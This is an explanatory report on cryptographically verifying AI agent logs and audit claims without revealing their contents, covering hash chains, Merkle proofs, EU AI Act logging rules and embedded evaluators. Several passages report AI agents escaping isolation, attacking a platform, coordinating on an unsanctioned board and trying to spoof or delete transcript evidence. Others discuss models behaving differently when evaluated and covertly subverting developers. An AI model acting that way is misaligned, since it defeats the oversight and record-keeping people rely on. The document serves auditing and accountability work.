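# Verifying AI system records without seeing their contents

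## What is being checked, and why the verifier may not look

Companies that build or run AI systems keep records such as logs of what a system did, stored conversations, test scores, and notes on how engineers trained a model. Regulators, customers, auditors and sometimes foreign governments want to check these records, but the companies often refuse or are not allowed to share them. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, can partly solve this problem by letting an outsider establish certain facts about a record without reading it, such as that nobody has altered it since a given day. Engineers developed most of the cryptographic tools before modern AI, to date digital documents and to monitor the certificates that identify websites.

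For example, a company might run an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on its own by opening files, calling other software and sending email. In March the agent takes 100,000 actions, and the log holds one record for each. In April a customer, worried about where its documents went, asks for assurance that the log is sound. The company is the operator, which runs the system and holds the records. The customer, or an auditor acting for it, is the verifier, which is not allowed to read the log. Even with permission, reading it at a minute per record would take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year.

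*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented but realistic record of this kind. It contains an identifier for the action, the agent's name and version, the user it acted for, the tool it called (here, one that sends email), the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and the time, to the second. Zhao also asks who wrote the record. It may have been the agent itself, the server that issues its permissions or the mail gateway that carries its messages, and a single operator may hold the logs from all three. How far a verifier can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it since.

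### The records and who wants them checked

Action logs like this one can cover more than email. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sorts their contents by who or what the agent is interacting with: another agent (messages, delegated tasks), a person (approval requests, decisions) or a piece of software (tool calls, file changes, results). A customer wants such a log checked to learn whether the agent kept within its permissions. An investigator wants it checked after something has gone wrong, when there may be a motive to tamper with it. Brömme was motivated by a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Brömme, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned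 message board. They also documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence, so even an honest operator can hold a falsified log.

Engineers also store a model's inputs and outputs in an inference log. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends such logs for tracing the inputs that cause unwanted behavior and for noticing when a system's performance drifts. Outsiders also rely on them in medicine and finance. According to *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2025), regulators and the ethics boards that oversee clinical trials expect every critical operation to leave a record that they can inspect months or years later. These operations include each access to data, use of the model and random assignment of a patient to a treatment.

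Test results matter most to buyers and regulators, who rely on them to decide whether a system is safe enough to use. They want to know that the score belongs to the version on sale and that the operator did not run the test many times and keep the best result. Records of training runs cover the data, code, settings and computing power that went into a model. A regulator might check them against a legal limit on computing power, a publisher might look for its books in the data, and a government might check whether a rival has kept an agreement to limit training.

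### Why the contents stay closed

Operators most readily cite trade secrecy as the reason for withholding records, since prompts, training methods and internal details of a model are worth money to a competitor. Personal data is another obstacle, because an agent that handles 100,000 pieces of office work will have logged names, addresses and quite possibly medical or financial details. Brömme advises keeping prompts, personal data and raw transcripts in the operator's own storage and releasing only hashes or other commitments. Some test results are dangerous to share, because a transcript in which a model finds a way into a bank's network also shows readers how to do it. The problem is worse between states, because the records that would best prove restraint in training are also the ones a rival would most like to copy.

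These obstacles differ in who can remove them. An operator can waive its own trade secrets by letting an auditor in under a confidentiality agreement, and many do, but it cannot waive its customers' privacy. Such an agreement does little to protect dangerous findings, because a single leak does the damage, and no court is available to enforce one between rival governments. Regulators can sometimes compel access. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, lets the European AI Office order operators to open their AI systems to it, though business secrets still limit how much of the Office's file a company under investigation may see. The case for checking records without seeing their contents is therefore strongest for personal data, dangerous findings and rival states, and weaker for ordinary commercial secrets, where a trusted auditor may be simpler and cheaper.

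### Four separate questions

Checking whether the log is sound involves four separate questions, and a method that answers one may not answer the others. Suppose the customer complains about a single email that the agent sent on 6 March.

Cryptographers say a record has integrity if no one has changed it. The operator might, for example, have gone back and replaced the recipient's address. Integrity is the easiest of the four properties to check.

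The verifier needs to check when the record existed. The operator might have written the whole log in April, after the complaint, and sealed it correctly the same day. The log would then be intact from April onward but would have no value as evidence about March. Brömme notes that an outside date can establish only that the record existed no later than that date. The action itself may have happened well before.

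One question is whether the log is complete, since a seal covers only the records that somebody put under it. The email may have no record at all, so that the log holds 99,999 genuine entries where it should hold 100,000. Zhao works through a case in which a signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the gateway that delivered the mail shows four.

One check is whether the record is true. A compromised logging program could drop the real message and record a harmless one in its place, and Brömme points out that the substitute would then pass every later check. In a milder example, another of Zhao's cases, the agent's log shows that somebody confirmed an email in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions never granted permission. The log entry is genuine and accurately records the confirmation, but it does not support the company's public statement that a person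 approves every external email.

Financial auditors have long separated some of these questions. Zhao notes that their standards treat "occurrence" (the recorded events happened) and "completeness" (every event was recorded) as different things to test. Terms in AI logging are less settled. The draft European standard on the subject, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, adopts an older definition of integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", whereas cryptographers use the word to mean only that data has not changed. A verifier who hears that a log is "integrity-protected" should ask which meaning the speaker intends.

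### Hash, commitment and signature

Verification relies mainly on three tools. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. The commonly used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the remaining characters are just as different. The same input always gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown input from its hash, except by guessing the input and testing the guess. There is also no known practical way to find a collision, which is two inputs with the same hash. Finding one for SHA-256 by trial would take on the order of 2^128 attempts, a 39-digit number.

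If the operator sends the customer the hash of the March log on 31 March, anyone who later recomputes the hash from the log can tell whether the log has changed since. The customer is not allowed to see the log, but an independent expert can do the check, or the operator can hash each record separately and show the customer only the one in dispute.

A commitment is a published value that ties its author to some data without showing the data. A bare hash comes close but has a weak spot. Say the operator publishes the hash of a test result that can only be "pass" or "fail". The verifier hashes both words, compares, and knows the result at once. The remedy is to put a long random number *r* in front of the message *m* and publish

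c = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. Now guessing is hopeless, because the verifier would have to guess *r* as well. To open the commitment later, the operator reveals *r* and *m*, and the verifier recomputes *c*. A good commitment is hiding (*c* gives away nothing useful about *m*) and binding (the operator cannot open *c* to a different message).

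Kao defines binding precisely for AI logs. Each event becomes a fixed number *k* of fields, and the system stores a hash of each field. An attacker wins by producing two different events that both pass the check against the same stored hashes. Two different events differ in at least one field, so a winning attacker has found two different inputs with the same hash in that field, which is a collision. The attacker's chance of winning is therefore at most *k* times the chance of finding a collision, which is negligible for a sound hash function. Kao does not prove hiding. The scheme as written adds no random number to the fields, so anyone who obtained the hashes could guess a field with few possible values, such as "approved" or "refused".

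A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key vouched for a specific piece of data. RSA, the oldest widely used method, works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the operator publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a record whose hash is 4 (real hashes are vastly larger), it raises 4 to the 7th power to get 16,384, then divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public numbers by cubing 16 to get 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves 4, the record's hash. If someone had altered the record so that its hash became 5, the two would not match. Anyone who factors 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret 7, so real RSA keys use a product of two primes that is more than 600 digits long.

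Kao's scheme signs the stored hashes of every event. An outsider who wants to pass off an event that never entered the log must either find a hash collision or forge a signature. The operator needs to do neither, because it holds the signing key. If it has not shown anyone its March signature, it can rewrite the log in April, sign the new version, and hand over a log that passes verification.

### What the law requires

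The legal duty to keep such logs is clearest in the European Union. The European Commission's *Article 12* page quotes the AI Act as saying that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organization using the system watch its operation. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces the list: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require hashes, signatures or a copy outside the operator's control, so an ordinary database that an administrator can edit could satisfy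 it. Zhao reports that a September 2026 draft from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, does require tamper-evident audit records for agents, but the draft is a work in progress and is not binding.

The July 2026 amendment postponed Article 12 without changing its wording. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The agent in the running example would fall under Article 12 if it screened job applicants, but probably not if it only answered routine mail.

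Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces this rule, and BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company compliance guide, gives the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Six months is a short time to keep evidence. If an operator deletes its March log in October, a verifier who arrives in December with a valid hash has no log to compare it with.

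Two technical standards are to fill in the detail. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation for logging, and the European prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Neither was final in the autumn of 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage when Smith wrote in early June, and Zhao found it still there in September. The European draft went out for public enquiry on 28 May and was listed as "under approval" on 29 September. CEN, the European standards body, gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before the first logging duties begin. It could come sooner, because ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported a decision to let key AI standards skip the final formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. Publication matters because an operator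 that follows a harmonized standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply. The 21 October 2026 update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) reported one such standard for the Act so far, on quality management.

The draft of prEN 18229-1 would go beyond the Act in one respect, by requiring operators of systems that could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. It also defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system functioned, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. This definition assumes the verifier can read the logs.

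## Fixing the claim and choosing the kind of access

Cryptography can confirm a statement about hidden records only after someone has defined exactly what the statement means, and companies' public statements are seldom exact enough. Suppose the operator in the running example announces that "a person approves every external email". The announcement doesn't specify which emails count as external, what a person has to do to approve one, which months it covers, or whose records would show the approvals. The operator's log will usually support the claim under some readings but not others, so the operator and a critic can each choose the reading that suits them.

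A verifier who receives only hashes and yes-or-no answers can't clear up a vague word in the claim by looking at what the agent did, so the two sides have to agree on its meaning beforehand. An auditor who is allowed to read the log can settle the meaning during the audit.

### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy the agent has to follow, including its version
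- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the verifier must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" can be seen to fail this test without examining any records. Zhao adapted the list from ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditors who check statements other than past financial accounts. Under that standard, an auditor asks before taking a job whether there are suitable criteria and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. In a check without contents, the verifier obtains a commitment to each record and answers about it, but the operator keeps the record. The decision rule matters more than usual in such a check because a program may have to apply it without anyone reading the records.

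Zhao's rule has three verdicts for a claim that every action of some kind met a policy. The verdict is "contradicted" when the records establish that an authenticated action in the claim's scope broke the policy. It is "supported" when evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action conformed. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

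Contradicting a claim takes far less evidence than supporting it. If one of the agent's 100,000 actions in March broke a policy that covers them all, that action alone disproves the claim that the agent complied. Supporting the claim requires all 100,000 to conform, plus evidence that no other action went unlogged. Zhao proves that the operator's own records cannot supply that evidence. When the breach consists of something missing, such as a permission that nobody gave, contradicting the claim also requires that the log meant to hold the permission be complete for the period. Otherwise, somebody may have given the permission and the record of it may have been lost.

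### One email claim in four states of evidence

Zhao narrows the announcement about external email to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. Under P-7, each such email must fall within a grant, a permission that the company's authorization server issues and logs. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once.

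Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The rewritten claim covers less than the announcement did because it leaves out emails without attachments, so a customer worried about text pasted into the body of a message would learn nothing from the check. It is better to discover this gap before paying for an audit.

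Zhao then examines the claim in several states of evidence. In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. The tool list lets the agent email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer, and the settings include an approval step. The configuration doesn't record what the agent sent, so the March claim is undecidable.

State B adds the three logs for an email of 4 March. The agent's log lists grant g-5531. The server logged at 10:02:11 that a user approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching hash that it computed itself. This email met the policy, but the March claim still lacks support because every other delivery needs the same match.

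State C covers an email that somebody confirmed only in the chat window, in this example one sent on 6 March. The gateway delivered it, with an attachment, to a press address, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no matching grant. This contradicts the March claim, whatever the other emails show. Zhao cites the IETF draft on agents, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The finding does not establish that the user did not want to send the email, or who is legally responsible.

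In state D, the agent's log records no grant for another email and lacks the identifier that would link the entry to other logs. The server's log for that hour was lost when the company moved its storage. This email is undecidable, and the auditor shouldn't report a violation, because a person may well have approved it. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. Without some such penalty, an operator could benefit from being careless, since losing a damaging log would spare it a "contradicted" verdict. In Zhao's remaining state, a signed log has one email too few, and the extra email is also undecidable.

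Zhao wrote these records for teaching and has not tested whether auditors who use the method reach better verdicts. Still, the case shows that a verdict may require little of the contents. In state B, the auditor compares a recipient, an attachment hash, a grant number and a few times. The three writers could each commit to those fields, and a verifier could confirm that they match without learning who received what. State C is harder because the operator must prove that a grant is absent from a log. In state D, even an auditor with permission to read everything could not reach a verdict.

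Claims about test results need equal care. Zhao's benchmark, CatchBench, scores methods for spotting agents that have more permissions than their tasks require. One set of rules scored 0.654 out of 1 across 1,187 agent configurations from six sources, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The rules' score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the source, and on two sources they did slightly worse than flagging everything. A buyer would therefore learn very little from an operator's cryptographic proof that the 0.654 was genuine. A useful claim would include the tested version, the result for each source and the score from flagging everything in that source.

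### The case for letting an auditor in

Once the claim is fixed, the two sides can decide how much the verifier may see. The usual arrangement is confidential access, in which an auditor reads the material, promises secrecy and reports conclusions. European regulators can demand this access under the AI Act's market surveillance rules, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, which require providers of high-risk systems to give the authorities "full access" to documentation and to training, validation and testing data. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authorities' tasks require, and it can be remote. The conditions for source code are stricter. An authority must give reasons, need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, and have exhausted checks based on data and documentation or found them insufficient.

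*Article 78* obliges the authorities, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code that they see in the course of their work. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page adds national security and criminal proceedings to the protected interests. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how, as a result, sensitive information goes to narrow audiences under confidentiality, while the public receives a summary of the training content. These powers mainly help regulators. Article 74 gives the customer in the running example no right to see anything, and companies' claims of trade secrecy make even the authorities' work harder, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

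How much an auditor needs to see depends on the question. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model itself, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and internal activity, and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results. Most of the records discussed in this report fall under outside-the-box access.

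Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, because no finite set of queries covers all possible inputs. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. With black-box access, an auditor can only look for signs of it in the model's answers. White-box access also lets the auditor check if a classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user identifies as conservative or liberal. If it cannot, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to users' politics. Some problems can be found only in the training data. For instance, researchers who audited widely used training sets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

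*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum for an informative audit, with fewer risks than deeper access. Its claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong, because it assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, which showed that engineers can program software to behave differently during an audit. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, lists models' awareness of being evaluated among the limits of testing a finished model. It also argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident,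 because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026 the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic went further and called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as it happens, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI.

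Companies have begun to try this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. METR will publish its risk assessment results, although Anthropic says it cannot make all the underlying information public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors in November and set out protocols for a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these assessments, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.

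The public still has to take much of the result on trust. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research may publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. It may, however, explain how these restrictions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

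Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Voluntary access also depends on the company's goodwill. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, in the same month as Amodei's first essay. Funding is also a difficulty. Policharla's *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2024) notes that auditors have typically been for-profit firms paid by the companies they audit. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should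 report it.

### The case for a check without contents

An auditor who has read a secret can leak it. Casper and colleagues think safeguards can reduce this risk to about the level a company already accepts from its own staff. An auditor could run tests through a remote interface while the model's weights stay on the company's servers, or work in a secure room on site. Contracts and professional rules could bind the auditor as they bind financial auditors. Employees may even pose a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. But the remote interface needs careful design, because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct part of the model.

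Even with such safeguards, personal data remains an obstacle. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that disclosing training data often conflicts with data protection law and with contracts. A verifier who holds only commitments and proofs has no contents to leak, but may still learn something from the number of records, their dates, and the answer to the claim.

A blind check is also more practical when many parties want to verify the records. Apollo Research's pilot will take 24 person-months for one assessor at one company. An operator with thousands of business customers cannot host an auditor from each, but it can publish one proof that all of them can check. Policharla sees this as an advantage of zero-knowledge proofs, which can let anyone verify a result without access to the model or its data. Customers would no longer have to rely on an auditor whom the operator pays, though they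 would still have to rely on whoever wrote the records.

Rival states may have no auditor they both accept. Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments, and he acknowledges that verifying their compliance is a challenge. Inspection between rivals is possible in principle. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. The precedent is imperfect because an inspector can measure a stock of uranium without learning how to build a better reactor, but one who reads training code may remember the method. A state that refuses inspectors for this reason might still agree to prove a narrow fact, such as that a training run stayed under an agreed limit on computing power.

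### Matching the access to the claim

Checking records without seeing their contents suits claims that a program can decide from well-defined fields. If the logs are complete, the March email claim is one of these, because P-7 depends on recipients, attachment hashes, approvals and times. If the policy had been that the agent "discloses no identifying information", somebody would have had to read the emails. Zhao lists such rules about meaning among the things that cannot be checked from these records.

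Access is also necessary when nobody yet knows what to look for, because nobody can write a proof about a failure that hasn't been described. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehavior that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed limits and change its searches as it learns.

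Some claims that look mechanical require judgment to check. One of the four claims that Apollo Research will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, meaning that they have not covertly worked against their developers' intentions. As with the March email claim, one authenticated attempt would contradict it, and supporting it would require records of all internal use. But no field in a log marks an action as subversion, so an evaluator has to read what the model did, ask the engineers about it and make a judgment.

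An operator can also combine the two approaches. If it deposits a hash of the March log with an outside party before the auditors arrive, it cannot show them a cleaned-up copy without being detected. If it later redacts evidence from their report, it can publish a commitment to the missing passage, so that a court or regulator with the power to demand the original can check that it is genuine. In the email case, the customer might accept a blind check of the whole month and ask an independent expert to read only the email of 6 March.

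## Sealing the records with hash chains and Merkle trees

Once the two sides have agreed on the claim, the operator seals the records so that any later change can be detected. Engineers usually hash each record separately and combine the hashes, so that the operator can prove a fact about one record while showing only hashes of the others. If the operator hashed the whole March log as one file, an expert checking one record would need all 100,000 to recompute the hash. The usual procedure has five steps: write each record in a fixed byte format, hash it, link it to the previous record, group the hashes into a tree, and sign the value at the top.

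### A fixed format for each record

A hash function works on bytes, and software can write the same record as many different sequences of bytes. JSON, a common text format for logs, doesn't fix the order of a record's fields, so one program may put the recipient before the time and another after it. It also leaves open whether a number appears as 5 or 5.0, and whether "é" is one character or an "e" followed by an accent. Each variant has a different hash. If the operator changes its database software and the new version reorders the fields, the log will fail the check even though its contents are the same, and a verifier who sees only hashes cannot distinguish this from tampering.

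*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents that uses deterministic CBOR, a binary format with a fixed field order and fixed rules for writing numbers. The paper still lists encoding edge cases among the things that could undermine the system in practice.

The opposite mistake is to encode two different records as the same bytes. If a program joins a record's fields without a separator, grant 55 for document 31 and grant 553 for document 1 both become "5531". Both records then have the same hash, so the operator can later claim to have recorded either one. Kao's proof of binding holds only if different records always have different encodings.

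The operator also has to decide what a record contains. The Flight Recorder stores eight kinds of information: the action the model proposed, the policy checks and their verdicts, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent consulted, the software versions, and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, which varies between providers and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns. Providers' contracts may also forbid customers to log it.

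The system keeps these contents, called the payload, in separate storage. A short event record holds the payload's hash, a sequence number, the time and the name of the tool. All later steps use only the event records, so a verifier can check them without seeing a payload, although the verifier can still read the times and tool names.

### Linking the records in a chain

A pile of separate hashes doesn't fix the order of the records or show that one has gone missing from the middle. A hash chain does both, because each link combines a new record with the link before it. Kao defines the links as

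ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ evⱼ),

where evⱼ is the evidence stored for event number *j* and ℓ₀ is a string of zeros. The last link, the head, depends on every event in the log.

A toy hash can show the effect by hand. It combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. Suppose the first three records have the hashes 17, 42 and 08. The chain starts from 00, so the first link is 3 × 0 + 7 × 17 = 119, which becomes 19. The second is 3 × 19 + 7 × 42 = 351, which becomes 51, and the third is 3 × 51 + 7 × 8 = 209, which becomes 09. If somebody alters the first record so that its hash becomes 20, the links become 40, 14 and 98, and a verifier who kept the old head of 09 will notice. The toy hash is not secure, because anyone can find other records that also lead to 09, which nobody knows how to do with SHA-256.

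Kao proves that an attacker's chance of producing two different logs with the same head is at most *n* times the chance of finding a collision, where *n* is the length of the longer log. In the proof, Kao compares the two logs backward from the head, and the first step where the inputs differ gives a collision.

The proof has a gap when the logs differ in length. The comparison may then reach the start of the shorter log without finding a difference, which means some link in the longer log equals the string of zeros. Kao counts this as a collision, but finding an input whose hash is all zeros is a different problem, so the proof must also assume that nobody can do it. That assumption is safe for SHA-256, and an operator can avoid relying on it by publishing the number of records with the head.

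A chain also puts every record into a single order, although agents often make several tool calls at once. The Flight Recorder records all of them through one writer and can tag calls that ran at the same time. Without the tag, a verifier might assume that two actions happened in the order the program recorded them.

An intruder who takes over the logging machine can alter an old record and recompute every later link. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) presented a defense that takes little computation and protects entries made before the break-in. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, also by Schneier and Kelsey, explains how it works. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each new link, it uses the key to compute a short code, replaces the key with the key's own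 hash, and erases the old key. An intruder who arrives after entry 5,000 finds the key for entry 5,001 but cannot run the hash backward to get the earlier keys, so cannot forge the earlier codes. The trusted computer, which kept the first key, can recompute all the codes.

This scheme protects an honest operator from an intruder. It gives the customer in the running example much less protection from the operator, which could keep a copy of the first key and rewrite the whole log. Simpler chains have the same weakness. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that writes each action of an AI agent as one line containing the previous line's hash. Anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. But if an operator deletes a day's records and recomputes the links, the file will still pass unless somebody outside the operator's control has kept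 the record count and the head.

### Grouping the hashes into a tree

Checking one record in a chain is also slow, because the operator has to supply every link between that record and the head. For a random record from the March log, that is about 50,000 hashes on average, or 1.6 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put the data needed for a log of 80 million events at about 800 megabytes. Their tree-based prototype needed about 3 kilobytes.

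Ralph Merkle described such trees in *A Certified Digital Signature* (1979). The records' hashes form the bottom row. The operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. The tree below shows this for a log of eight records, r1 to r8, using the toy hash. Record r5 is the disputed email of 6 March.

```
                                20
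                ┌───────────────┴───────────────┐
                90*                             50
        ┌───────┴───────┐               ┌───────┴───────┐
        45              65              84              14*
    ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐       ┌───┴───┐
    17      42      08      63      29      71*     54      36
    r1      r2      r3      r4      r5      r6      r7      r8
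```

The verifier already holds the root, 20. To prove that the email lies under it, the operator supplies record 5, or just its hash, and the three starred values. These form the inclusion proof, which an expert who may read the email checks as follows:

1. Hash record 5, which gives 29.
2. Combine 29 with its neighbor 71. The sum is 3 × 29 + 7 × 71 = 584, which leaves 84.
3. Combine 84 with 14, the hash for records 7 and 8. The sum is 3 × 84 + 7 × 14 = 350, which leaves 50.
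4. Combine 90, the hash for records 1 to 4, with 50. The sum is 3 × 90 + 7 × 50 = 620, which leaves 20, the root.

If the operator had changed the recipient's address so that the record's hash became 30, the same steps would give 87, 59 and 83, and the proof would fail. The expert sees nothing of the other seven records except three hashes. A verifier who isn't allowed to read the email can start from the hash 29 and confirm that the operator had committed to some record at that position.

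In his own example, Merkle also checks the fifth of eight items with the same three neighboring values. He wanted to let people verify single-use signature keys without storing them all, and he estimated that preparing a tree for a million signatures would take about an hour on 1979 hardware.

Real Merkle trees need one precaution that the toy example leaves out. Every inner value is the hash of two other hashes, so a cheat could join those two hashes and present them as a single record, and the proof would pass. Crosby and Wallach prevent this by putting a 0 in front of each record and a 1 in front of each pair before hashing, so the hash of a pair cannot serve as the hash of a record.

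The operator finally signs the root together with the number of records, which stops it from disowning a root it has handed over. The inclusion proofs need no signatures of their own, because a verifier recomputes the signed root from them. Signing only occasionally saves a lot of computation. Crosby and Wallach's prototype, which made a new commitment for every event, handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when they moved the signing elsewhere.

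### Proofs for 100,000 records

Adding a level to the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Sixteen levels hold 65,536 records, which is too few for the March log, so it needs seventeen, which hold 131,072. A proof then contains 17 SHA-256 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes in total.

Because 100,000 is not a power of two, the records don't fill a single complete tree. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains the usual solution, which is to divide the log into complete trees of decreasing size and join their roots from right to left. The March log divides into trees of 65,536, 32,768, 1,024, 512, 128 and 32 records. A proof for a record in either of the two largest trees needs the full 17 hashes, and proofs for the last 1,696 records need between 10 and 13.

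The Flight Recorder instead fills an incomplete tree by repeating the last hash. As a result, a log that ends with one copy of a record has the same root as a log that ends with two, so a verifier has to use the sequence numbers or the signed record count to rule out the extra copy.

Measurements agree with the arithmetic. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a Merkle log for agents on personal computers and measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, at 10,000 records. Zhang also tried 100,000 records but found the test impractical because the program reloaded all the stored hashes each time it added a record. Merkle trees don't require this reloading. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* describes storing each level of the tree in its own file, with each new record adding just under two hashes on average. All the hashes for March would take about 6.4 megabytes.

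### Showing that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers the log at only one moment. Suppose the customer received a root on 15 March, when the log held 50,000 records, and another on 31 March. Both roots could be valid even if the operator had rewritten some of those 50,000 records in between. To rule this out, the operator supplies a consistency proof, which shows that the later log begins with exactly the records in the earlier one. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* credits Crosby and Wallach with making such proofs short.

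Suppose the verifier received its first root when the toy log had only six records. That root combined 90, for records 1 to 4, with 84, for records 5 and 6. The sum is 3 × 90 + 7 × 84 = 858, and its last two digits give the root, 58. The log has since grown to eight records, and its root is now 20. The operator sends three hashes: 90, 84 and 14. The verifier combines 90 with 84 and gets 58, the old root. Then it combines 84 with 14 to get 50, and 90 with 50 to get 20, the new root. Both roots were computed from 90 and 84, so the first six records are the same in both versions of the log.

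If the operator had altered record 5 in the meantime, the value for records 5 and 6 would be 84 in the old tree and 87 in the new one. With a real hash function, the operator could not find one set of hashes that produces both roots. Crosby and Wallach show that a consistency proof needs at most twice as many hashes as the tree has levels. For the March log, the proof needs at most 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kilobytes, and the verifier never receives a record.

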